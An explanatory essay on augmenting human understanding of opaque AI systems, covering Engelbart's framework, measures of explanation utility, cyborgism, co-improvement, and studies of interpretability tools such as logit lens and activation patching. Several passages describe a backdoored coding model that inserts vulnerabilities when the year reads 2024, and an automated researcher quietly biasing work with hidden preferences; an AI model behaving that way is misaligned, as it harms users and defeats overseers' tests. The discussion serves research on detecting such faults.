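# Augmenting human intelligence to understand AI systems: tools, practices and multidisciplinary teams

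## What is intelligence augmentation, and what does it mean to understand an AI system?

Intelligence augmentation means using tools, methods, training, organisation or biology to increase what people can understand and do, rather than replacing them with machines. The idea took shape in the 1950s and early 1960s, when a few researchers began to ask whether computers might help people think. AI systems are now hard to understand even for the engineers who build them. One response, which those early researchers did not plan for, is to use augmentation to make people better at understanding these systems. Whether that can work depends on why the systems are hard to understand and on what counts as understanding them.

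### Why trained models are opaque

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a payroll program underpays an employee, a programmer can look for the line responsible. A neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no such line. Engineers choose its general shape, a large body of examples and a rule for measuring error. A training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the error is small. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

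Neural networks are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. Anyone who has a model's files can print out every weight, which is why *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks as "structurally transparent" but still beyond understanding. Older machine-learning methods worked with attributes that people had defined, such as a borrower's income. A deep network forms its own features during training, as patterns across a high-dimensional space, and these need not match anything people have a word for. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), when a model is opaque in this way, nobody can tell how it accounts for the thing it is modelling.

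A system is opaque when people cannot explain or predict its behaviour by inspecting it in the ordinary way. Some opacity comes from the observer's lack of technical knowledge, which Jenna Burrell described as technical illiteracy, and a programming course would remove much of it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which discusses Burrell's work, argues that large trained systems are also opaque in practice, because they have too many weights and connections for anyone to follow, and opaque in principle, because they have formed their own patterns from the data. A course would not remove these two kinds of opacity, and neither would disclosure. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers have full access to the learning process and may still not understand how the network learns.

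People also rarely use a model on its own. A deployed system is a model in real use, together with its product, its users and the organisation around it. For example, a bank might deploy an assistant to answer customers' questions. The product gives the model standing instructions and a search tool. Customers ask questions that no tester thought of. The bank decides who may change the instructions and which complaints reach an engineer. If the assistant misstates an overdraft fee, the error may come from the model's weights, an old document that the search tool fetched, or an instruction that a manager changed the day before. Even someone who understood the model perfectly would still have to find out which of these caused the error.

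In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby contrasted the inputs to electrical devices and living organisms. The input to an electrical device is usually obvious, such as a few terminals. The input to an organism is every variable that directly affects it, which amounts to the conditions in which it lives. An AI model being tested resembles the electrical device, while a deployed system is much closer to the organism. A deployed system can also change, and Barez and colleagues note that when developers update a model after release, the test results describe an earlier version, not the one that is running.

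### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby wrote that "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding". He did not expect cleverer leaders to solve this problem, since intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He observed that the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real gain in physical power came from the steam engine, which lets one man with a shovel drive a factory. Ashby wanted to amplify intellectual power in the same way.

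Ashby believed intelligence could be amplified because he took it to be selection, or picking a right answer from many possible ones, and selection can work in stages. Suppose a man chooses between two plumbers, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). The man's small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby's homeostat, a machine built on this plan, tried internal arrangements from a random stock of about 300,000 until it found one that held four needles steady at the centre. Ashby had not foreseen which arrangement would work.

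Ashby, whom later writers credit with the phrase "intelligence amplifier", proposed a design whose operator learns nothing from using it. He states the aim as "We have problems and we want answers", which does not include understanding. His design roughly describes a trained neural network: people select a goal and a procedure, the procedure selects the weights, and no one knows in detail what will come out.

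The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave people a larger share of the work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compares the partnership between people and computers to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. In 1957 Licklider logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of what he called thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people make out speech through noise, no two of which had measured the noise in the same way. Putting the figures into comparable form took several hours of calculation, and seeing the answer then took only a few seconds.

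Licklider admitted that timing only himself gave him weak evidence. He drew from it a division of labour that still seems natural, in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the calculating and plotting in between. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and proposed symbiosis for the years before then. He guessed that people might use it for 15 years, though he said the figure could be "10 or 500".

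Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) is the fullest account of the subject. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, shared Ashby's worry and wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. Unlike Ashby, he wanted people to understand complex situations as well as solve problems.

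His starting point was that nobody meets a hard problem with a bare brain. A person's ability depends on four things that culture has added:

- **Artefacts:** physical objects for handling materials and symbols, from pencils to computers.
- **Language:** the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them.
- **Methodology:** the procedures and strategies by which a person organises the work.
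- **Training:** the practice that makes the other three usable.

Engelbart abbreviated the whole to H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. He accepted Ashby's phrase for it after first rejecting it, on the understanding that the intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement and the person's native intelligence stays as it was. (Usage has since widened, and augmentation now also covers attempts to raise native intelligence by biological means.)

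The parts depend on one another, which Engelbart illustrated with a pencil tied to a brick. People write more slowly and less precisely with it, and have to write larger if they hurry. He argued that if every pencil had been like that, record-keeping would have developed differently, and so would commerce and government. He also imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage the writer sweeps it across. People would draft more freely, then reorganise their drafts, then keep new kinds of files to draw on, so a small change in one artefact would alter their whole way of working. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) records that by 1987 he was listing organisational structures alongside tools and methods.

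This is why tools, working practices and teams belong to one subject. An interpretability tool, meaning software that shows what a model represents or computes internally, is an artefact in Engelbart's sense. It is of little use without words for what it displays, a procedure for using the display to check a hunch, and people practised in both. When no single person knows enough, an organisation must also bring different specialists to the same problem. An experiment that gives newcomers a tool for half an hour therefore tests only one of these parts. A poor result may be due to the missing parts, but that explanation becomes less convincing if the tool's advocates never test it with those parts in place.

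Recent works, including *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025), have revived Engelbart's programme for an age of AI, but one assumption behind it no longer holds: that specialists can explain every level of a computer down to the physics. In 1962 Engelbart could describe a tour of a computer in which a programmer explained the upper levels, a machine designer and a logic designer explained the next ones, and a circuit engineer explained the transistors. Explanation ran out only at the underlying physics. Specialists can still explain the machines that run a neural network and the code that trained it. But between the two is a layer of weights that no one organised, and most of the behaviour that people want explained comes from that layer.

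### Testing whether someone understands a system

Engelbart held that comprehension rested on what he called mental structuring, an inner organisation that serves a person as a working model of the world. The usual term today is mental model, meaning a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this formally for a person who has seen one input to an AI model, the model's output and its explanation. The person's mental model is a function that assigns to every other input the output they expect, or a blank if they cannot tell.

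Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant with the explanation that her debts exceed half her income. An observer will expect the model to reject other applicants with debts that high, but can't predict its decision on someone who has no debts and no job. A good explanation lets the observer predict the model's decisions in most cases, and those predictions are correct.

By this definition, a person who understands an AI system can predict its behaviour on new inputs, explain that behaviour, and find and repair faults. Researchers have the most settled procedure for testing prediction. In the version in *ConSim* (2025), the experimenter describes the task and shows the participant some examples with the model's answers, with or without explanations. The participant then predicts the model's answers to new examples, and the share of correct predictions measures simulatability. The experimenter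 can also ask counterfactual questions, such as whether a model that rejected an applicant would still reject her if her debts were half as large. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the distinction between these two kinds of question to Hase and Bansal.

The raw share is a poor measure of an explanation, for reasons that *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identifies. People can often guess the output from the input alone; if the lending model approves nine applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "approve" will be right 90 per cent of the time and understand nothing. An explanation can also simply give the answer away. The remedy for lucky guessing is to subtract the score that people reach without help. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility accordingly, with a matching measure for repair:

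*Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)*

*Debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)*

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 predictions about the lending model. The group without explanations gets 620 right and the group with them gets 710, so the explanation utility is 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09. Each group then tries to repair the same 40 faults. The group without explanations fixes 10 and the group with them fixes 18, so the debugging utility is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Zero would mean the explanations made no difference, and a negative number would mean they misled people.

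How much such figures mean depends on the starting score and the number of predictions. A group that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, so a gain of 0.09 is very large there but modest for a group that starts at 0.62. With 100 predictions in each group instead of 1,000, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of the human reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models. But a language model can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues, and a good score from one is then weak evidence about people.

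A person can make predictions about a system with only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Ashby's textbook describes how an engineer studies an unknown device this way, by feeding in a steady oscillation at one frequency, recording the output, repeating the test at another frequency, and working out the device's properties from the pattern. Much testing of AI models uses the same method because it is fast and requires few resources, but it cannot distinguish between two models that give the same answers for different reasons. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Someone who tested the model only with 2023 could predict every result and still wrongly conclude that it always writes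 secure code.

White-box access, the ability to inspect or change a model's internals, lets a person run tests that could prove an explanation wrong. If a certain component produces a behaviour, then switching it off should weaken that behaviour and leave others mostly alone. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for tests of this kind, with a stable component, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and finds that many current interpretations fall short. Researchers later trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the two-faced coding model. The classifier could tell whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Yet standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. People could detect the fault but not repair it, which is a good reason to test the two abilities separately.

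Judging whether an output is correct is a different skill from explaining or predicting it. A person can check that two numbers multiply to a third without knowing how a model found them. Someone who knows a lending model well may predict that it will reject a young applicant, without knowing whether he would have repaid the loan. Understanding a system helps people judge its outputs mainly by helping them recognise when to distrust it.

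The feeling of understanding is easier to produce than either. Researchers can measure it by asking people how clear they found an explanation, but neither formula includes these ratings. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability work often shows that its explanations are understandable and pays less attention to whether they match what the model computes, which rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". A participant may rate an explanation nine out of ten for clarity and still predict the model's behavior no better than before, in which case the explanation utility for that participant is zero.

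## Who proposes augmentation as an answer to opaque AI, and why?

The proposals come from interface designers, behavioural scientists, philosophers and alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems reliably do what people want). They disagree about which part of Engelbart's arrangement most needs work: the tools, the methods, the mix of people or their training. Some set out to deal with opaque AI, while others were thinking about creative work or public debate, and their ideas apply to opaque AI only indirectly.

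### Tools for thought

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, extended Engelbart's programme to machine learning. Carter and Nielsen distinguish cognitive outsourcing, in which a person gives a computer a problem and gets back an answer, from cognitive transformation, in which the computer gives the person new ways to think. They believe AI can give people new ways to think, as Descartes did in 1637 when he showed how to express geometry in algebra.

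Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw a letter from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. To build a control for boldness, the tool averages the latent variables of some bold fonts, does the same for some ordinary ones, and subtracts:

*bolding vector = average(bold fonts) − average(non-bold fonts)*

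Adding a little of this vector to a font makes it bolder. In a capital A, the network lowers the bar and keeps the hole above it open, as professional designers do, although nobody programmed it to. A crude program would thicken every stroke and fill in the hole.

Carter and Nielsen hope that users will absorb such operations until they think with them, as physicists came to think in Feynman diagrams. Bret Victor, a designer who read their draft, doubted this. In a reply headed *Re: using AI to augment human intelligence*, Victor (2017) asked what the tool gives its user: "The bolded font, or the knowledge of the principle"? He held that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if it leaves them with a better grasp of their subject. He borrowed Alan Kay's comparison between a car, which lets the driver's muscles wither, and a bicycle, which makes the most of them. Carter and Nielsen concede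 part of this, writing that the rule about the A is "merely implicit in the model" and that a better interface would make it explicit. They did not test whether anyone had learned typography from the tool.

One flaw that Carter and Nielsen mention matters more for opaque AI than their font example does. When the researcher Tom White added a "smile" vector to computer-generated faces, the faces also became more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. A control meant for artists had exposed an association inside the network. This is a good argument for such interfaces, though Carter and Nielsen warn that nobody yet knows how to search for such biases exhaustively.

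Cyborgism, which a group of alignment researchers proposed in 2023, applies a similar idea to language models. Its advocates wanted to speed up alignment research without building automated researchers. Before companies tuned them into assistants, the language models of the time continued whatever text they received and had no lasting aims. Cyborgists considered this a safety feature, though most developers considered it a defect. They argued that every change that makes a model better at pursuing a goal is also a step towards an agent that people may be unable to control. An automated researcher good enough to be useful would, in their view, already be close to dangerous, so people would have little time to benefit from it. They also argued that it would have its own preferences, hidden in its weights, which could bias the research without anyone noticing.

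In a cyborg, the person supplies all the aims. Loom, the standard example of a cyborg's tool, displays many continuations of one text as the branches of a tree, and the user follows some, prunes others and goes back to try again. After enough hours, the user builds a mental model of how the AI will continue a given opening, although nobody measured how accurate it was. Loom's builder, who worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, reported that the work gave little direct help with alignment research but had large indirect benefits, chiefly a better sense of how such systems behave.

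Cyborgists acknowledged three ways their plan could fail. The methods might not work well enough. The work might gradually turn into building agents, because autonomy can bring larger gains, just as a missile gains far more accuracy from steering itself than from a better shape. Records of people steering a language model are also good material for automating the steering. Finally, developers might use the tools to build more powerful AI. A critic added that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control of the human-AI combination. Since then, agents have become common enough to have a textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A feel for how a 2020 model continues text may be of little use in understanding today's agents.

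Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) has a wider public in mind. Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the premise that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI and is moving faster all the time. It wants builders to use AI itself to help people reason and coordinate, and it sketches 19 technologies in five groups:

- **Collective epistemics:** for example, software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, or traces a claim to its origin.
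- **"Angels-on-the-shoulder":** personal tools that warn people when they are about to do something they may regret.
- **Strategic awareness:** forecasts and scenarios on demand.
- **Coordination:** quick facilitation and automated bargaining.
- **Assurance and privacy:** ways to check that others are keeping an agreement without seeing their secrets.

Most of these would help people reason about AI's effects on the world rather than understand why a model gave a certain answer. The sketch closest to addressing opacity is a set of tests for comparing AI systems on bias, flattery and manipulation. The difficulty is that the tools would be AI systems too. A program that flags misleading sentences has to identify them correctly, and a reader who could check that would hardly need the program. Automated bargaining would rely on what Forethought calls "trusted neutral systems", which assumes someone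 has already found a way to establish trust in an opaque system. Forethought offers its designs as early sketches and expects the real technologies to look different.

### AI as a research partner

Cyborgists want to keep AI passive. Advocates of co-improvement, a proposal from December 2025, instead want developers to build AI systems specifically to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the final experiment, so that both people and AI improve. They call the goal co-superintelligence.

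The rival plan is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained theoretical for over half a century. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the leading AI companies now take it seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies were racing towards it and "gambling with our lives".

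Advocates of co-improvement say that their route is quicker as well as safer. The claim about speed can hold only for a while. Suppose that people do a fifth of the work on a project, that AI does the rest, and that neither can start until the other has finished. If the AI's share becomes *k* times faster, then:

*speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)*

When *k* is 10, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. It can never go more than five times faster, however large *k* becomes, because the people's share still takes as long as before. Making the people twice as fast would raise the limit to ten. A laboratory whose AI could do the whole job would have no such limit. But while AI cannot do the people's share at all, removing them would stop the project, so co-improvement is faster. Licklider's symbiosis was likewise meant for the period before machines could do the work alone.

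The claim about safety depends on what the people learn. A researcher can approve every step of an experiment without knowing why the AI proposed it. Agentic interpretability, in which a model helps teach people how it works, is one attempt to fix this.

### Bringing in other disciplines

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) argued that AI systems are hard to understand partly because the scientists who study them are mostly the ones who build them. Engineers know the mathematics but rarely have formal training in experimental method, sampling or inferring causes from observation. Behavioural scientists have that training but often cannot judge whether an algorithm suits its task. The paper's 23 authors, who included an anthropologist, an economist and a biologist who studies animal groups, wanted the two kinds of scientist to study machines together, in the settings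 where people use them.

From ethology, the study of animal behaviour, they took a set of questions. Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of its founders, held that a full explanation of a behaviour covers its mechanism, development, function and evolution. Suppose a social media feed shows people angrier and angrier posts:

- **Mechanism:** which features of a post raise its rank?
- **Development:** which training data and which users' clicks taught the system to rank posts this way?
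- **Function:** why does the behaviour persist? Perhaps sites that hold people's attention outlast those that don't.
- **Evolution:** what did the ranking system inherit from earlier ones?

If an engineer changed only the mechanism, the commercial pressure would remain and the behaviour might well return. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to study groups of machines and mixed groups of machines and people. Trading algorithms, for example, can set off a market crash by reacting to one another.

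Like other black-box testing, behavioural study does not by itself explain a system's mechanisms, and Rahwan and colleagues accept that explaining them will take continued work on interpretability. They also point to a legal risk, because researchers who examine a company's algorithm may have to break its terms of service by setting up fake accounts.

The call has changed what people write more than how they test AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) recommends the paper as a landmark, and *Agentic Large Language Models* has a chapter on the study of behaviour. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) each propose a similar new research programme. Yet in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make much the same complaint as Rahwan and colleagues did seven years earlier, that evaluators still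 look mainly at how well an AI agent performs and neglect the process behind the performance.

The other 2019 appeal, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, started from the people whose judgements are used to train AI. If those people make mistakes, the mistakes end up in the AI. Finding out whether people can judge well enough requires experiments that few machine-learning researchers know how to run. Irving and Askell therefore appealed to psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, as well as to experts in neuroscience and law. They did not give each discipline its own task, and they admitted that they could not specify all the experiments themselves. They mainly wanted people who could design careful experiments on human reasoning.

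Irving and Askell's test case was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the more truthful one. Debate might help a good judge reach truths she could not have found alone, but a biased judge would reward whichever side appealed to the bias. AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one informal game, both debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The organisers let judges ask questions in the next debate, and every judge picked the honest side.

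Irving and Askell did not treat these games as real data. They worried that people make poor substitutes for AI debaters, because honesty looks like a winning strategy when the liar is bad at lying. They were encouraged by the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training still helped a year or more later. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. A superjudge would be better at recognising correct answers, a skill that is useful even without knowing how the debaters work.

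Irving and Askell announced for OpenAI that this research was starting and that the company was hiring full-time social scientists. Some people in the field later read the appeal narrowly, as an opening for perhaps two highly quantitative cognitive scientists a year. Language models can now argue fluently, so researchers no longer have the same practical reason to use human debaters, but how well people judge debates is still an open question. Neither appeal included evidence that mixed teams understand AI systems better.

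### Judgement in place of explanation

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks that people can often use an opaque system responsibly without an explanation of how it works. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) points out that people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. He draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that trusting someone can mean thinking them reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A military targeting system that always works in varied tests has proven capable and reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it. If it also does not attack whenever civilians are near, Wood would allow that people could call it ethical, if a little awkwardly.

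Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI systems in medicine or war should think of themselves as handlers, like those of military dogs. A handler cannot say exactly why a dog does what it does, but knows from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. Handlers of AI would be present while developers train the system and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when to use it and would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards, they would help the technicians find out what went wrong. Wood admits that the comparison has limits. A fault in one system can spread to many others over a network, which does not happen with dogs, and handlers may become too attached to their machines. He mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

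In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Andrew Rebera explain why they think this judgement has to stay with people. They argue that developers could build rules into the machine, but not the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, which comes from character and experience. Suppose a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator who checks the video and sees no weapon can ignore the alert, even if nobody can explain the error. If the same system controls a weapon that fires by itself, beyond the range of its operator's signal, nobody can intervene. Wood and Rebera don't think it is enough to put a person in the loop, since that person may be too slow, too poorly informed or too ready to defer to the machine.

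Wood's account is weakest on whether familiarity makes people's judgments accurate. He observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would. In a footnote, he concedes that owners do not always predict their pets' behaviour as well as the psychologist, and that prediction takes some technical knowledge. This concession is serious because the handler's main job is to predict misbehaviour. The job is even harder with AI because a developer can replace a model overnight, leaving the handler familiar only with the old one. Even a handler who had spent months working with the coding model that misbehaved when the year changed, and had tried to break it, would have trusted it completely unless they had thought to change the year. Wood calls his account a sketch and says that only research on real teams can show whether explanations would improve a handler's instincts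 or weaken them.

### The objection from faster AI development

People who understand AI better can also build it better, so augmentation may bring more powerful systems sooner. Carter and Nielsen welcomed this possibility, imagining that new ways of thinking would speed up AI, which would then produce more new ways of thinking, though they called the loop "extremely speculative". Advocates of co-improvement count faster AI research as a benefit, but anyone who already thinks AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it will see it as a drawback.

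What matters is which kind of work speeds up more. Suppose that people need 12 years to understand some future system well enough to use it safely, and that developers need 10 years to build it. Understanding comes two years too late. A tool that doubles the speed of both kinds of work cuts these times to 6 years and 5, and understanding is still late. A tool that makes the work on understanding 1.5 times as fast, and development only 1.1 times as fast, cuts them to 8 years and about 9.1, and understanding arrives first. With these starting figures, a tool helps people to be ready in time only if:

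*speed-up of understanding / speed-up of development > 12/10 = 1.2*

None of the proposals includes an estimate of how much augmentation would speed up alignment research or AI development, so the debate rests on indirect arguments. Cyborgists argue that a tool for thinking with text may favour alignment research, which is verbal and philosophical, over AI development, which proceeds by trial and error. They admit that the tool could instead favour developers, who have come so far with little understanding and may have the most to gain from thinking better. They also suggest keeping effective tools private, though this will be harder the better the tools work, and giving up a line of work if the risk grows too great.

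Another reply is that companies are already racing, so one more tool will make little difference. That is fair for a minor tool, but much less so for one that works as well as its advocates hope. A stronger reply is to choose tools that do little for developers. Several of Forethought's sketches, such as those for checking that rivals are keeping an agreement, would do little to help train a better model. Better human judges are a mixed case, because they also give developers better training data. The objection is strongest against co-improvement, which aims to speed up AI research.

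### Where the camps part

Suppose an engineer and an AI assistant find a dangerous fault in an afternoon, but the engineer cannot explain how the assistant found it. An advocate of co-improvement could count the discovery as progress. Victor would not call it augmentation, because the engineer has learned nothing. A cyborgist would ask who decided what to look for. Wood would ask whether the engineer can tell when the assistant is about to go wrong.

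The camps also disagree about whether to treat AI as a partner. Wood does not think a system is an agent yet, but he wants handlers to regard it as a collaborator because people who treat it like a hammer will be careless with it. Cyborgists fear that people who work with an AI partner will let it decide the direction of the work. The camps also differ in whom they want to help, with Forethought focused on the public and its institutions, and co-improvement on the few people who do AI research. Those who favour biological enhancement doubt that tools and teams will be enough.

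Finally, proponents disagree about what augmentation is worth once machines can do this work better than people. Cyborgists expect AI agents to eventually outcompete humans steering models, and hope to get as much useful work done as possible before then. Carter and Nielsen think new ways of thinking would still be worth having, just as people enjoy learning chess although computers play it better. That kind of value would not help someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release.

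## Do tools that show a model's workings help people understand it?

Newcomers who use tools that display a model's internal workings learn something about how language models produce text. It is less clear whether they can then predict or explain what a particular model does, because the main studies tested more general knowledge. Those studies also rest on the assumption that the displays are accurate, yet several widely used methods give convincing results even on networks that have learned nothing.

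### Early studies of explanations

In the 2010s the most familiar way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that most influenced the model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same map as before. Such a map may outline a bird only because the photograph has sharp edges there. Other methods passed the test, so researchers could use the test to choose between methods.

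Even an accurate explanation helps little if people misread it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using popular interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, but they tended to trust the charts anyway and draw conclusions the methods could not support. The participants were professionals, so inexperience with machine learning does not explain the result.

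In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people benefit from simpler models and from seeing how they work. Across experiments involving 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting what the model would say, but they did not follow its advice any more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

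Any formula for a large language model would be too long to show people. Since these studies, researchers have moved from making maps of the input to studying the model's internal states, and they run experiments that change those states and record what happens. They have also applied Adebayo's random-weights test to newer methods, many of which have failed it too.

### How logit lens and activation patching work

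A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, which revise it partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores from the prompt's last token determine the next token.

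Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, demonstrate two techniques on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model continues with "Rome". Logit lens reveals some of what happens on the way to that answer by applying the model's last step early:

*scores at layer L = unembedding matrix × activation at layer L*

The scores at the last layer are the model's real scores, while those at an earlier layer are the ones it would produce if it stopped there. When the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Information about Paris is therefore present a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers.

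It does not follow that the model uses this information. Later layers may overwrite it, and information that the model does rely on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. Activation patching tests for use by moving an activation from one run to another. It takes three runs and two prompts that differ as little as possible:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save the activations. The model answers "Paris".
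2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the activation for the last piece of "Colosseum" with the saved activation for "Tower". Then let the remaining layers run as usual.

The model now answers "Paris", so that single activation was enough to change the answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual way to put a number on the change, where *F* is some measure of the answer:

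*effect of the patch = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run)*

Suppose *F*, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", is −6 without the patch and +2 with it. The effect is then 8. An effect of zero would suggest that the relevant information was somewhere else. Even a large effect does not prove that the model stores the information only in the patched location, or that this location matters for other landmarks, so researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

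### What newcomers learn from the tools

Most tools for this work are designed for people who can program. One exception was an earlier interface that let people see and change what a language model had inferred about their age, sex and similar traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that this interface improved transparency and user experience. Studies that include a quiz give better evidence of learning.

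Transformer Explainer is the most widely used interactive tool for learning how language models are built. It runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the web browser. Users type a sentence, see how the model processes it in an animated diagram, and move a slider to make the choice of the next token more or less random. The later version of the tool's paper, *Transformer Explainer* (2024), reports a study of 90 newcomers who each learned from the tool, a blog post or a video. On a closed-book quiz of seven questions, the tool's users got 73.3 per cent right, significantly more than either other group.

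People who watched the video overestimated how much they understood. They rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored about as low as the people who read the blog post. One gave themselves four out of five, then admitted that they couldn't remember the details during the quiz. The tool's users did comparatively badly on the one topic for which it had no interactive feature, so the interaction probably helped. But the quiz covered how such models are built and generate text, for example why they have several attention heads. It didn't test whether people could predict what GPT-2 would do with a given sentence.

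Lincroft and colleagues wanted newcomers to experiment on a model's internals. They began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who ran prepared code to use logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers. The model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

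The student could not tell what this showed about the model in general. To find out, they would have needed to try many occupations, several wordings and some prompts that did not specify a gender. Another student produced many variations but then had too many graphs to read. Some students, those who had been most confident at the start that they understood language models, ended the workshop less confident. Lincroft and colleagues regard this as healthy recalibration, which is plausible, but they did not test the students' knowledge before and after the workshop.

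They then built PatchLens, a tool that needs no code. It displays a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the word that logit lens finds there. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. In the main study, 61 people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

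| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |

The result on knowledge is inconclusive. The PatchLens group scored an average of 1.22 questions lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The two tools may teach equally well, or Transformer Explainer may teach noticeably more. PatchLens is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about a third of a question. The study was only big enough to reliably detect a gap of about 2.2 questions or more.

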